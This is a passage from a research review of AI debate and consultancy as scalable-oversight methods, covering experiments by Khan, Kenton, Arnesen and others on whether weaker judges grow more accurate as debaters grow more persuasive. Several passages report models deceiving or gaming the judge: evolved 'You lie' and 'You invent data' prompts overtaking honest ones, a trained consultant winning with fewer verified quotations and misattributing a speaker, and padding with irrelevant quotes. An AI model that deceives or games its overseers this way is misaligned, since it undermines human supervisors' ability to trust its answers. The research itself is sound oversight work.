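The main human study used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 for every debater and consultant, so it did not vary persuasiveness. The human figures in the table show that people judge more accurately with debate than with consultancy, but not how their accuracy changes with persuasiveness.

Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with the same judges while they developed the study. In the first, GPT-4 models debated with no selection of arguments. Later ones used GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 selection, critiques, new instructions and different word limits. Accuracy in debates without questions from the judge stayed between 86% and 92% in all seven and in the main study. So people judging unselected GPT-4 arguments were about as accurate as people judging best-of-16 arguments, though each experiment used different questions and the researchers changed several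 things at once.

Accuracy may have had little room to improve. Readers with the text in front of them scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. The ceiling in this experiment is probably somewhat higher, because its stricter filter kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

In January 2024 the researchers chose two weaker debaters to test on people, with 32 new questions and 519 judgements. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had an Elo rating of 79, averaged over the three AI judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60, compared with 141 for GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. People were less accurate with either of the weaker debaters than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. The two models were also less persuasive as consultants.

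This supports the view that more capable models produce more informative debates, for people as well as for AI judges. It doesn't test whether making one model more persuasive helps people, because the comparison is between different models. The AI judges' ratings also predicted people's accuracy poorly. People were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although their ratings differed by 139 points, and clearly more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo, which was rated only 62 points above Claude 2.1. The researchers conclude that people and AI judges are persuaded by different things. AI judges' ratings are therefore an uncertain guide to which debaters would help people most.

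### What quotations and extra rounds contributed

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies in which the models could only argue, or could only quote, to see what the judge was learning from. GPT-4-Turbo was both the best-of-16 expert and the judge. Judge accuracy fell in both formats when the models couldn't quote, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

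So the arguments made the judge less accurate, because the models' own words helped the wrong side more than the correct side. The researchers kept the arguments only because debates that include them are more natural for people to read and closer to how people use language models. Human writers' arguments had not helped the judges in the 2022 experiments either. In a survey halfway through the 2023–24 study, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations.

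Selection for persuasiveness seems to have helped the judge by bringing better quotations into the debate, even though it also made the surrounding prose more convincing. It worked because the software gave true evidence an advantage that false evidence could not have. On a task where the judge can't check the evidence, the same selection would only make the prose more convincing.

Replies between debaters also did little to improve AI judges' accuracy. When the researchers varied the length of debates from one round to six, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became much less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held steady. Neither side has answered the other after one round, so if a judge does as well then as after three rounds, rebuttal can't be the main source of debate's advantage here.

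That also makes it less likely that the single-speech format explains why Anthropic's trained debaters failed to improve accuracy. The researchers chose three rounds mainly because it was the fewest that let a debater criticise its opponent and then defend itself. They suggest that accuracy stopped rising because the correct side ran short of well-chosen quotations, and their analysis of the human judges' mistakes supports this.

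### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth (2025)

A developer who has an answer key can select debaters for making the judge accurate rather than for being persuasive. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared these two aims on QuALITY questions, again with the story hidden from the judge.

The researchers left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions that told a debater how to argue. They began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the instructions competed in a tournament, the researchers discarded the worse half of each family, and a model wrote new variants of the survivors. When the aim was persuasion, an instruction's rating depended on how often it won; when the aim was truth, the researchers rated pairs of instructions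 by how often the judge reached the correct answer after a debate in which each debater followed one of them. After 20 generations, they tested the 15 instructions with the highest ratings.

They measured how well each set of instructions carried over to new questions with the generalisation gap,

$$G=\text{accuracy on training questions}-\text{accuracy on new questions}$$

A large positive gap means that the instructions suited the training questions and worked less well on others. The researchers tried three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and four sizes of question set, ranging from 3 to 100 questions. The persuasion aim gave the lower gap in 10 of the 12 combinations. In *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, a bachelor's thesis on the same experiment, Reedi counts eight of the 12 as statistically significant. The biggest difference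 was with the smallest model and three questions, where the gap was −2.3 points for persuasion and 11.7 for truth.

The gap is a poor measure of which aim produces better debaters. Selection for truth uses the answers to the training questions, so it can fit them too closely, especially when there are only three. Selection for persuasion has much less opportunity to do this because it never uses those answers. Instructions that nobody had optimised would also have a gap near zero. Accuracy on new questions matters more, and there Reedi and colleagues claim only that persuasion frequently matched or exceeded truth.

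The results were also less consistent with more data. With 100 questions, the persuasion and truth gaps were −0.4 and 0.2 points for the smallest model, −0.3 and −1.9 for the middle one, and −0.4 and 2.8 for the largest. The two conditions also differed in more than their aim. In the truth condition, instructions evolved in pairs, and the model that wrote the variants was asked to make them more truth-seeking instead of more persuasive.

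The more relevant finding is a correlation of 0.89 between an instruction's Elo rating and judge accuracy on new questions. This agrees with the 2024 trend, and differences between models can't explain it because all the instructions were given to the same model. But it rests on one run with the smallest model and ten questions. It also includes a family of instructions that the researchers deliberately bred to lose, and a group of very bad debaters can produce a strong correlation even if the good ones hardly differ from one another.

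Another run, with the smallest model on 100 questions, is less encouraging. Instructions based on rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family, which had started from instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them in the last two. The judge's instructions in this experiment included nothing about verified quotations, so the judge had no evident way to tell a real passage from an invented one. Reedi and colleagues say that developers should not optimise for persuasion alone, because doing so can reward deceptive strategies.

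## The same test on mathematics, code and logic (Kenton et al., 2024)

Khan and colleagues found their trend using questions about one set of science-fiction stories. In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, and in six of them the judge could see everything the debaters could.

| Task | What the questions are about | Hidden from the judge |
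|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Facts in Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard science | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | Very hard science | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods that models tend to repeat | Nothing |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, solved in code | Nothing |
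| PrOntoQA | Formal logic in plain English | Nothing |
| MMMU | College subjects, with images | Nothing |

For the mathematics task, the researchers had a model write 32 short programs for each problem, then picked one that produced the right answer and one that did not. One problem is to work out how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Each debater defends one program, and the judge decides which is right. For the logic task, the researchers took a correct chain of reasoning and made a wrong version by swapping "is" and "is not".

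Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments in the main experiments. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, the weakest. All four models are now several generations old. Debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and for each turn Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the most persuasive of four drafts. Each task contributed 128 questions.

### Debate compared with an unaided judge

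Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, both on tasks where the text was hidden from them and on text-only tasks where they could see the problem. Outperforming a judge who answers alone is a harder test for debate.

| Judge | Debate against no help, hidden-text tasks | Debate against no help, visible-problem tasks (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
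| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think the first and last rows of the table are weak evidence about visible problems. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. For the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, they conclude that debate had a small benefit or none. Even the GPT-3.5 result is modest evidence, because if debate had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one judge would show a result that strong about one time in seven.

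Debate also had a clear ceiling on the hidden-text tasks. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it simply read the source itself.

### Debater Elo and judge accuracy

The researchers compared the persuasiveness of five debaters: the four models above and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 selection. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, with no rebuttals. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 debates between them, spread evenly over the nine tasks. The researchers used 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula, so a 100-point lead predicts a 61% win rate here, compared with 64% on Khan and colleagues' scale.

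On hidden-text tasks, stronger models had higher ratings, and judges were more accurate when those models debated. On visible-problem tasks, debater ratings and judge accuracy both varied less. Kenton and colleagues describe the overall effect as relatively small, and the improvement as narrower in range and less consistent than on QuALITY alone.

The separate ratings for correct and incorrect sides help explain the difference. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, often by a wider margin on visible problems. But judge accuracy in self-play rises only if this margin grows as debaters improve. Kenton and colleagues found that it grew slightly on the hidden-text tasks and showed no clear trend on visible problems.

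The ratings are also imprecise. By a rough calculation, 512 debates across nine tasks and ten pairs of debaters give each pair about 17 hidden-text debates and 28 text-only visible-problem debates. A win rate from 17 debates has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Fitting all the pairs together reduces the error in the ratings, but the experiment could still have missed a modest trend. The researchers conclude that stronger debaters raise accuracy across a range of tasks, but their visible-problem results give that conclusion little support.

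As in Khan and colleagues' tournament, most of the variation came from comparing different models. The one comparison within a model is less favourable to debate. Kenton and colleagues concluded in the first version of their paper that best-of-4 selection had raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy, whereas best-of-N had seemed to help on QuALITY. They call this a mildly negative sign for training, since best-of-N is meant to approximate training. The result is weak evidence either way, because choosing among four drafts applies little optimisation pressure. Cutting debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference.

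### The dispute over the consultancy baseline

Debate's consistent lead over consultancy depends partly on the rule that a consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that researchers should compare debate with a consultant that chooses its own answer and is rewarded for convincing the judge.

Suppose a judge accepts correct answers 80% of the time and wrong ones 70% of the time. If the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge is right in (80 + 30)/2 = 55% of cases. A consultant that always chose the answer the judge was more likely to accept would choose the correct one every time. Roger proposed using the trained consultant's choice as the final answer, which in this example would always be right. So a judge that does only slightly better than chance in ordinary consultancy could still provide a good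 training signal.

The argument holds only when the correct answer is easier to defend. If the two acceptance rates were reversed, the consultant would always choose the wrong answer, whereas with random assignment the judge would still be right 45% of the time.

Roger also argued that open consultancy could beat debate when a judge's reactions are erratic. The outcome of a single debate depends on how the judge happens to react, while a trained consultant learns which kind of answer wins on average. He added that, especially in mathematics, a model assigned a side gains nothing from an honest calculation that might come out against it, while a model free to choose its side can calculate first and then defend the result. He gave trained open consultancy a 70% chance of beating both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY, and a 50% chance on GPQA.

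One of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments replied in the comments that nobody had meant ordinary consultancy as a practical method. They had assigned answers at random to measure how much a judge learns from each format. If a model that is usually right chooses its own answer, a judge can score well by always agreeing with it. A judge can't do this in a debate between two assigned answers, so the two accuracies would not be comparable. The researcher added that open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy makes sense for diagnosing how well debate works.

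Akbir Khan, the lead author of the QuALITY experiment, objected to the assumption that correct answers are easier to defend. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two and choose one. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought it was unclear when, and on which tasks, that would start to matter.

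Random assignment is a fair way to measure what a judge learns from a format. But it exaggerates how much a developer would gain by switching to debate, because in ordinary RLHF the model already chooses its own answer.

### What changes when the model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy and open debate without running new sessions. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly and kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for the answer it gave. For open debate, they used the existing debates and labelled the debater arguing for that answer the protagonist. The model's direct answer was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of text-only visible problems and 71% of image questions.

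Judges sided with the open consultant at least as often as with the protagonist in a debate, and a wrong consultant convinced them about as well as a right one. Debate made them much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting correct ones. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On visible problems, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

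Debate can catch more errors and still score lower overall because the model is usually right. When 88% of its answers are correct, each point of accuracy lost on correct answers cancels about seven points gained on wrong ones. The ratio is about five to one at 84% and about two and a half to one at 71%. A weak judge can score well in open consultancy by deferring to the model. The results, corrected for a coding error in the first published version, show that weak judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as Gemini Pro 1.5 answering alone.

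For training, a judge's ability to catch errors matters more than its overall score. If a judge approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, its feedback doesn't discourage the model's existing mistakes and may reinforce them. Judges still catch more errors with debate than with consultancy, even without random assignment.

This experiment doesn't test Roger's prediction, because the consultant chose the answer it gave when asked directly. A consultant trained to win approval might choose whichever answer is easier to argue for. Judges also did worse when the consultant in this experiment argued for its own wrong answers than when it argued for wrong answers assigned at random. The researchers' explanation is that the questions the consultant gets wrong may be unusually hard.

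### A mathematics replication and a trained judge

Another group repeated the comparison in 2024 on a smaller scale, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K with 100 generated wrong answers and proofs. Seven models held single-turn debates with one another before four judges. Judges were only slightly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and not consistently more accurate than judges working unaided. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate.

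One possible reason is that persuasiveness has little to do with mathematical ability, in which case there is no reason to expect more persuasive debaters to make the judge more accurate. GPT-4o was among the most capable of the seven debaters, but both Llama judges ranked it last and GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked it sixth. GPT-4o ranked itself fifth and GPT-3.5-Turbo first. Judges also tended to favour debaters from their own model family. The experiment was small and allowed no rebuttals, so it is weak evidence about longer debates between trained models.

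Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges were part of the problem. Developers usually train models to answer questions directly, so the models are less used to judging debates, and training them to judge might help. George and colleagues (2024) tried this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, using MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as chemistry, law and history. For each question, they kept the correct answer and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose the most plausible wrong one.

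They trained each judge on 500 finished debates with the correct answers attached. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge on the same questions and answers without the debates, so that both kinds of judge would get any benefit from practice with the questions. They then tested the judges on 1,000 new questions.

| Judge | Blind | GPT-4o debaters | GPT-4o debaters, best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
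| GPT-3.5 | 69.2% | 73.15% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0% | 79.25% | 79.75% |

When GPT-3.5 judged copies of itself, its accuracy was 69.75%, almost the same as the blind judge's. George and colleagues found that its accuracy rose with the debaters' strength, measured by Elo. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge never beat the blind judge, whoever was debating. The rise with Elo is the best evidence from 2024 that the hidden-text trend can also appear when the judge sees the whole problem.

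A commenter pointed out that the judge had trained on debates by GPT-4o, so it may have been less accurate with weaker debaters simply because their arguments were less familiar. George replied that the debaters' ratings were roughly the same with an untrained judge. That makes the ratings more credible, but unfamiliarity could still explain the lower accuracy.

Best-of-4 selection provides little support for a trend either. It did not significantly change GPT-4o's rating, and its accuracy gains of 2 points and half a point are small given that each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. When the researchers trained judges on debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, debate brought no improvement, and they suspect the judges learned to ignore the debates. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called the MMLU results very preliminary.

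### Why a quotation may help more than a step of reasoning

A judge can use a verified quotation immediately. In the debate about Teena, the line about dinner counted against the wrong answer as soon as debater A quoted it.

Suppose the wrong program for Joy's 120 pages returns 300, the number of minutes. Debater A can point out that the question asks for hours, and that at 24 pages an hour the answer is 5. No software verifies this argument, so the judge has to follow it, and debater B can offer a calculation that looks just as orderly. A judge who can tell which calculation is right could probably have solved the problem alone.

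Kenton and colleagues found direct signs of this difficulty when they read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Only one mistake came from poor debating by the honest side, whereas in Khan and colleagues' human study, most of the wrongly judged debates involved poor quotations from the honest debater. A more skilled debater can find better quotations but can do less to help a judge that fails to recognise a correct argument. However, the logic sample is very small, and the judge was as capable as the debaters.

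The 12 mistakes on TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the dishonest debater exploited an ambiguous question. Two came from poor debating by the honest side, two from an inattentive judge and one from a logical error. In the last, the question required outside information that the judge could not check.

Debate can also help in fewer cases when the judge sees the whole problem. In their early trials with GPT-4 as both debater and judge, Khan and colleagues found that debate beat the other methods only on TruthfulQA. Valentine, one of the researchers, explained that debate mostly made accuracy worse where the model already did well alone, and that where it did badly, the debaters could not make valid arguments. He did not consider a few weeks of trials without training strong evidence against debate. Still, his explanation suggests that debate needs problems that the debaters can solve and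 the judge cannot, but whose solutions the judge can follow once they are explained. Hiding a text from the judge creates such problems artificially, even when the debaters and judge are copies of the same model.

Debate still gives mixed results with more recent models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies, with no text hidden from the judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as judge from 84.85% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the topic, improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Debate can therefore help without verified quotations, but these experiments used only one debater model and did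 not test whether making it more persuasive would help further.

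## Training debaters by self-play (Arnesen et al., 2024)

Most of the evidence up to mid-2024 came from comparing different models, so the debaters that argued better were usually also better readers. In September 2024, Arnesen and colleagues used a single model. They trained it to win debates, saved copies at successive stages of training, and measured the judge's accuracy with each copy. The questions again came from QuALITY, on which Anthropic's trained debaters had produced no clear gain a year earlier.

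The debates followed Khan and colleagues' format but had two turns instead of three. The judge read all four speeches, chose a winner and gave a confidence between 50% and 100%.

### Retraining the judge

The researchers wanted to use the judge's confidence as the reward, so the judge had to be calibrated, meaning that verdicts it gave with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time. Ordinary GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and sided with consultants too readily.

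Arnesen et al. fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the earlier experiments with human judges. They trained it to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels, not the right answers, so roughly one in ten of its training examples may have pointed to the wrong answer. They also trained it to write its confidence as a number, but the probabilities it gave to each debater's name when naming the winner were better calibrated. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated on new transcripts of both debate and consultancy.

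For consultancy, the researchers also told the judge that the consultant would be defending the wrong answer half the time, and that it should reject an answer if a consultant on the correct side would have had better arguments. After this they left the judge unchanged, so it never trained on speeches from the new debaters.

### Growing a debate into a tree

The debater was Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The researchers used a version that the company GradientAI had adapted to read much longer texts, so that a whole story would fit. It debated poorly without further training. In one published transcript of a debate about what a man wants to ask his girlfriend, it greets the "ladies and gentlemen" and never quotes the story.

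The researchers first trained the model to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 by human debaters and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling. They then trained it further by self-play, in which it debated copies of itself and learned from the judge's reactions.

Preference training requires pairs of speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. To get them, the researchers had one debater, the target, write two speeches at each turn while its opponent wrote one. The target's two opening speeches created two versions of the debate, and its two second speeches in each version produced four complete debates.

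Suppose the target is defending answer A about Teena, that she and Eddie go prospecting and eat lunch. With invented confidence levels, the tree might look like this:

| Target's opening | Target's second speech | Judge's confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the lunch | Quotes the line about dinner | 0.80 |
| Quotes the lunch | Calls the isotope lesson irrelevant | 0.60 |
| Describes the lunch without quoting | Quotes the line about dinner | 0.45 |
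| Describes the lunch without quoting | Calls the isotope lesson irrelevant | 0.35 |

A second speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence at the end of that debate. An opening's score is the average over the two debates that began with it, here 0.70 with the quotation and 0.40 without. The tree yields three pairs, whose scores differ by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Averaging gives an opening credit for the position it leaves the debater in, but the score is noisy because it comes from only two debates.

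None of this requires the correct answer. If the judge had preferred the speeches without quotations, training would have favoured those instead.

### The loss function

Arnesen and colleagues' variant of Direct Preference Optimization uses the size of the difference between two scores as well as its direction. For two speeches $y_0$ and $y_1$ with scores $r_0$ and $r_1$, they calculated a target probability of preferring $y_0$:

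$$P=\sigma(\gamma r_0-\gamma r_1)$$

The constant $\gamma$, which was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy, sets how much a difference in scores affects the target. The function $\sigma$ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the example, the three targets are $\sigma(2.1)=0.89$, $\sigma(1.4)=0.80$ and $\sigma(0.7)=0.67$.

The model under training has its own implied preference between the speeches:

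$$P_\theta=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The symbols are those of the standard objective, with $\pi_\theta$ for the model under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model and $x$ for the debate so far. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5. Training then minimises

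$$\mathcal L=-P\log P_\theta-(1-P)\log(1-P_\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{imitate}}(y_w)$$

The first two terms are the cross-entropy between the target and the model's preference, which is smallest when $P_\theta=P$. The last term, which has a small weight of $\alpha=0.005$, is meant to make the better speech $y_w$ more likely. It appears in the paper as $\alpha\pi_\theta(y_w)$. Minimising that expression would make the better speech less likely, so it is evidently shorthand for an ordinary imitation loss, which falls as the speech becomes more likely.

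At the start of training the two models are identical, so $P_\theta$ is 0.5 for every pair. For the pair of openings, $P_\theta$ reaches the target of 0.89 when the term in square brackets is $2.1/0.5=4.2$. The odds of writing the opening with the quotation rather than the one without have then grown by a factor of $e^{4.2}$, or about 67. For the pair whose scores differ by only 0.10, the odds should change by a factor of about 4. Standard preference training would count the preferred speech in both pairs simply as the winner and keep raising its odds over the other, however slight the judge's preference.

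The researchers also tried other ways of turning confidence into reward, including the log odds that Anthropic had used. With log odds, much of the training went into winning debates more decisively when the debater would have won them anyway. After one round of training, the model rewarded with plain confidence beat the log-odds model in 58% of debates. Both beat a model trained in the standard way.

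The full training used 1,252 questions. Each question produced two trees, one with each side as the target, which together gave six pairs, for a total of 7,512. The researchers then had the improved model generate another 7,512 pairs and trained the imitation model again from the beginning on both sets. They trained consultants the same way, except that no opponent answered their speeches. All the results below come from model copies saved during the final training run.

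### Win rates and judge accuracy

The researchers tested these copies on 433 questions about stories that did not appear in the debates used for imitation. Against an average debater from the tournament, the imitation model won 31% of its debates and the fully trained model won 67%. The fully trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the imitation model.

Judge accuracy in self-play was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained model than with the imitation model ($p<10^{-6}$). This was the first time that training debaters to win had made the judge measurably more accurate. The researchers had not updated the judge or rewarded the debaters for its accuracy.

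The two win rates imply that training raised the debaters' skill by about 260 Elo points. Accuracy averaged 77% over all the copies, and near that level, a gain of 4 percentage points means the gap between the correct and incorrect sides widened by about 40 Elo points. By this rough calculation, training made debaters on both sides much more persuasive but helped the correct side only slightly more.

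A gain of four points is about 17 of the 433 questions. With one debate per question, that gain could not produce a p-value below one in a million, even if every changed verdict had changed for the better. The test must therefore pool more judgements, presumably from copies of the model saved partway through training. The p-value is good evidence that accuracy rose over this training run, but it doesn't show how much the gain would vary if the researchers trained the model again. In a separate run with one-turn debates, accuracy also rose with the debaters' skill, which makes a fluke less likely.

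Judge accuracy rose significantly with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. To sort the questions, the researchers had the imitation model choose which answer to defend. They classed the 66% on which it chose the correct answer as easy and the rest as hard. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on easy questions and 65.7% on hard ones. A judge that simply deferred to the imitation model's choice would have got every hard question wrong.

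### Why consultancy was flat and not falling

Training raised the consultant's win rate from 36% to about 50% (50% in the paper's results, 52% in its discussion), but judges' accuracy showed no relationship with the consultant's skill.

Khan and colleagues had found a steep fall in accuracy. Part of the difference may arise because a debater's win rate limits how accurate the judge can be. A win rate of 52% still allows up to 98% accuracy, so this limit did not force accuracy down in this study.

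Wrong answers became more convincing even though accuracy stayed flat. If accuracy was 68% at both the start and end of training, which is its average over all the copies, the judge went from accepting 54% of correct answers to accepting 68%, and from accepting 18% of wrong answers to accepting 32%. Both rates rose by 14 points because both had room to rise, unlike the rate for correct answers in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

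On this reading, the two results are compatible, and more training might have lowered accuracy here too if the retrained judge had come to agree with consultants as often as Khan and colleagues' judge did. Its initial agreement may have been low partly because of its training data. It had learned from consultancies by people and GPT-4-Turbo, and the researchers suspect that it discounted the small model's speeches because they were unfamiliar.

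The trend was significant in debate and noisy in consultancy, but that doesn't establish that the two trends differ. The consultants' win rate also covered a narrower range than the debaters', which makes a trend harder to detect. When the researchers trained one-turn consultants, accuracy rose with skill, though not significantly (p > 0.15). The experiment is therefore much better evidence that debate training helped the judge than that consultancy training couldn't help.

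### Single, ensembled and double consultancy

Debate differs from ordinary consultancy in several ways. The judge hears both sides and can compare them directly, and the debaters train against an opponent and can respond to its arguments. Arnesen and colleagues added two new forms of consultancy to separate the effects of these differences.

In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads one consultancy for each answer, separately, and the researchers average its confidence levels. Suppose the judge gives answer A 80% after reading the case for A, and gives answer B 70% after reading the case for B. In ordinary (single) consultancy, the judge has agreed with the consultant both times and is right once. In the ensemble, B's 70% counts as 30% for A, so A averages (80 + 30)/2 = 55% and the verdict is A. Averaging cancels the judge's general tendency to agree, so the verdict depends on which case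 was more convincing.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' cases and gives one verdict, as in a debate. But the consultants never see each other's speeches, and they were trained to win single consultancy, where they had no opponent.

| Format | What the judge reads | Training | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | No opponent | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both sides, separately | No opponent | 72% |
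| Double consultancy | Both sides, together | No opponent | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, together, with replies | Against an opponent | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer added 4 points, and reading the two cases together added another 3. Only the remaining 2 points came from training against an opponent and letting the debaters reply. So a developer could get most of debate's advantage over single consultancy without training against an opponent, by having one model argue each side and showing the judge both arguments.

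Those last 2 points came mostly from hard questions, where debate led double consultancy by 65.7% to 62.0%. On easy questions, it led by only 82.5% to 82.2%.

The averages also don't show how accuracy changed during training. As the models became more skilled, judge accuracy rose in debate but not in double consultancy, even though the judge read both sides together in both formats. Reading both sides explains why accuracy was higher in these formats than in single consultancy, but not why it improved with skill only in debate. That difference must come from the training or the replies.

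### Debates without replies

Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work largely through refutation, with each debater exposing the flaws in the other's case. To test this, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of debaters for single-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other. The judge was as accurate in these debates as in two-turn debates.

Replies therefore did not produce the gain, so the remaining explanation is the training. In both single-turn debate and single-turn double consultancy, the judge reads one speech from each side, and only the models' training differs. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every copy of the debater than with any copy of the consultant, and the difference was significant for every consultant except the last. That exception matters because the last copy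 is the fully trained consultant, which is the one a developer would use.

The replies may have failed to help partly because they were poor. In the published debate about the man and his girlfriend, one fully trained debater claims that its opponent's quotation is not in the story, then quotes the same sentence itself, which the software marks as genuine. It had already made this accusation twice in its opening speech, before it could have read anything from its opponent. A judge learns nothing from such a rebuttal, and a more capable model might have written a better one.

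However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar result on different tasks, code and logic. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

### What the models learned

The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitation model's. In the debate about the girlfriend, the imitation model argues that the man wants to live with her for a while, and its evidence is one short question in which he asks her to be "provisionally mine". The trained model quotes the whole proposal he has rehearsed, including the words "at the moment" and "for a while". A judge who can't read the story learns more from the longer quotation.

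Some of the extra quotes were not useful. In the same debate, the trained opponent twice quotes a long passage in which the man kicks a broken lift door, which has no bearing on what he wants to ask. Quoting more evidently impressed the judge, and a debater can quote more without finding better evidence. Still, it improved accuracy overall in this experiment, probably because a longer search of the story turns up more evidence for the correct side.

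The fully trained consultant, by contrast, used 70% fewer quotations than the imitation-trained one, although this varied so much that the trend was barely significant. Its second speeches added almost nothing, repeating 98% of their quoted material from the first. In one published transcript, the second speech copies the first nearly word for word.

The consultant in that transcript also puts quotations in ordinary quotation marks, without the marking that lets the software verify them. If the researchers counted only marked quotations, some of the measured fall in quotations may reflect this change in formatting. Even so, the judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations from a consultant, and the consultant won more often while providing fewer of them.

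In another transcript, the trained consultant quotes a real line from a story but gives the wrong speaker. It attributes "You've had your eye on her for some time" to the official accused of jealousy, when another character says this to him. The software can verify the words but not who spoke them. In a debate, an opponent who had read the story could have pointed out the error.

To test whether the models had learned only how to persuade their training judge, the researchers had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same copies. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The researchers infer that debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned what happened to persuade their training judge.

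The correlation only partly supports this. The consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, so random error would lower their correlation more. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo also come from the same developer, so the same tricks may fool both. Agreement about which debater is more persuasive also does not show whether the second judge became more accurate.

### How far the result reaches

Arnesen and colleagues suggest that tactics such as unsupported claims and repetition help a debater less when there is an opponent. An unsupported claim looks weaker beside one backed by evidence, and repetition works equally well for a true and a false answer, so rewarding it can't improve the judge's accuracy. This explanation fits the changes in quotation and the results of the one-turn debates. But it depends on the judge preferring evidence to anything else the debaters could offer, and the judge had learned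 from people who were told to trust verified quotations.

The debaters were also far less capable than the judge. The debating model had eight billion parameters, and its only advantage over the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, was access to the story. Debate is meant for cases where the debaters are more capable than the judge, and a small model may be unable to find the arguments that would fool such a strong one. The researchers acknowledge that access to a text may be a poor substitute for superior reasoning, and that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with long, tangled arguments whose flaws an honest opponent can't briefly explain.

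The researchers tested one kind of question and one small model, and the gain was 4 points. They took the shape of the trend as a sign that further training would increase the gain, but they did not train further. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained larger models in 2026, but they also changed the task and the comparison. Their model wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems instead of defending an assigned answer, and they compared debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's approval instead of with consultancy.

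## Training a single model to win approval from human judges

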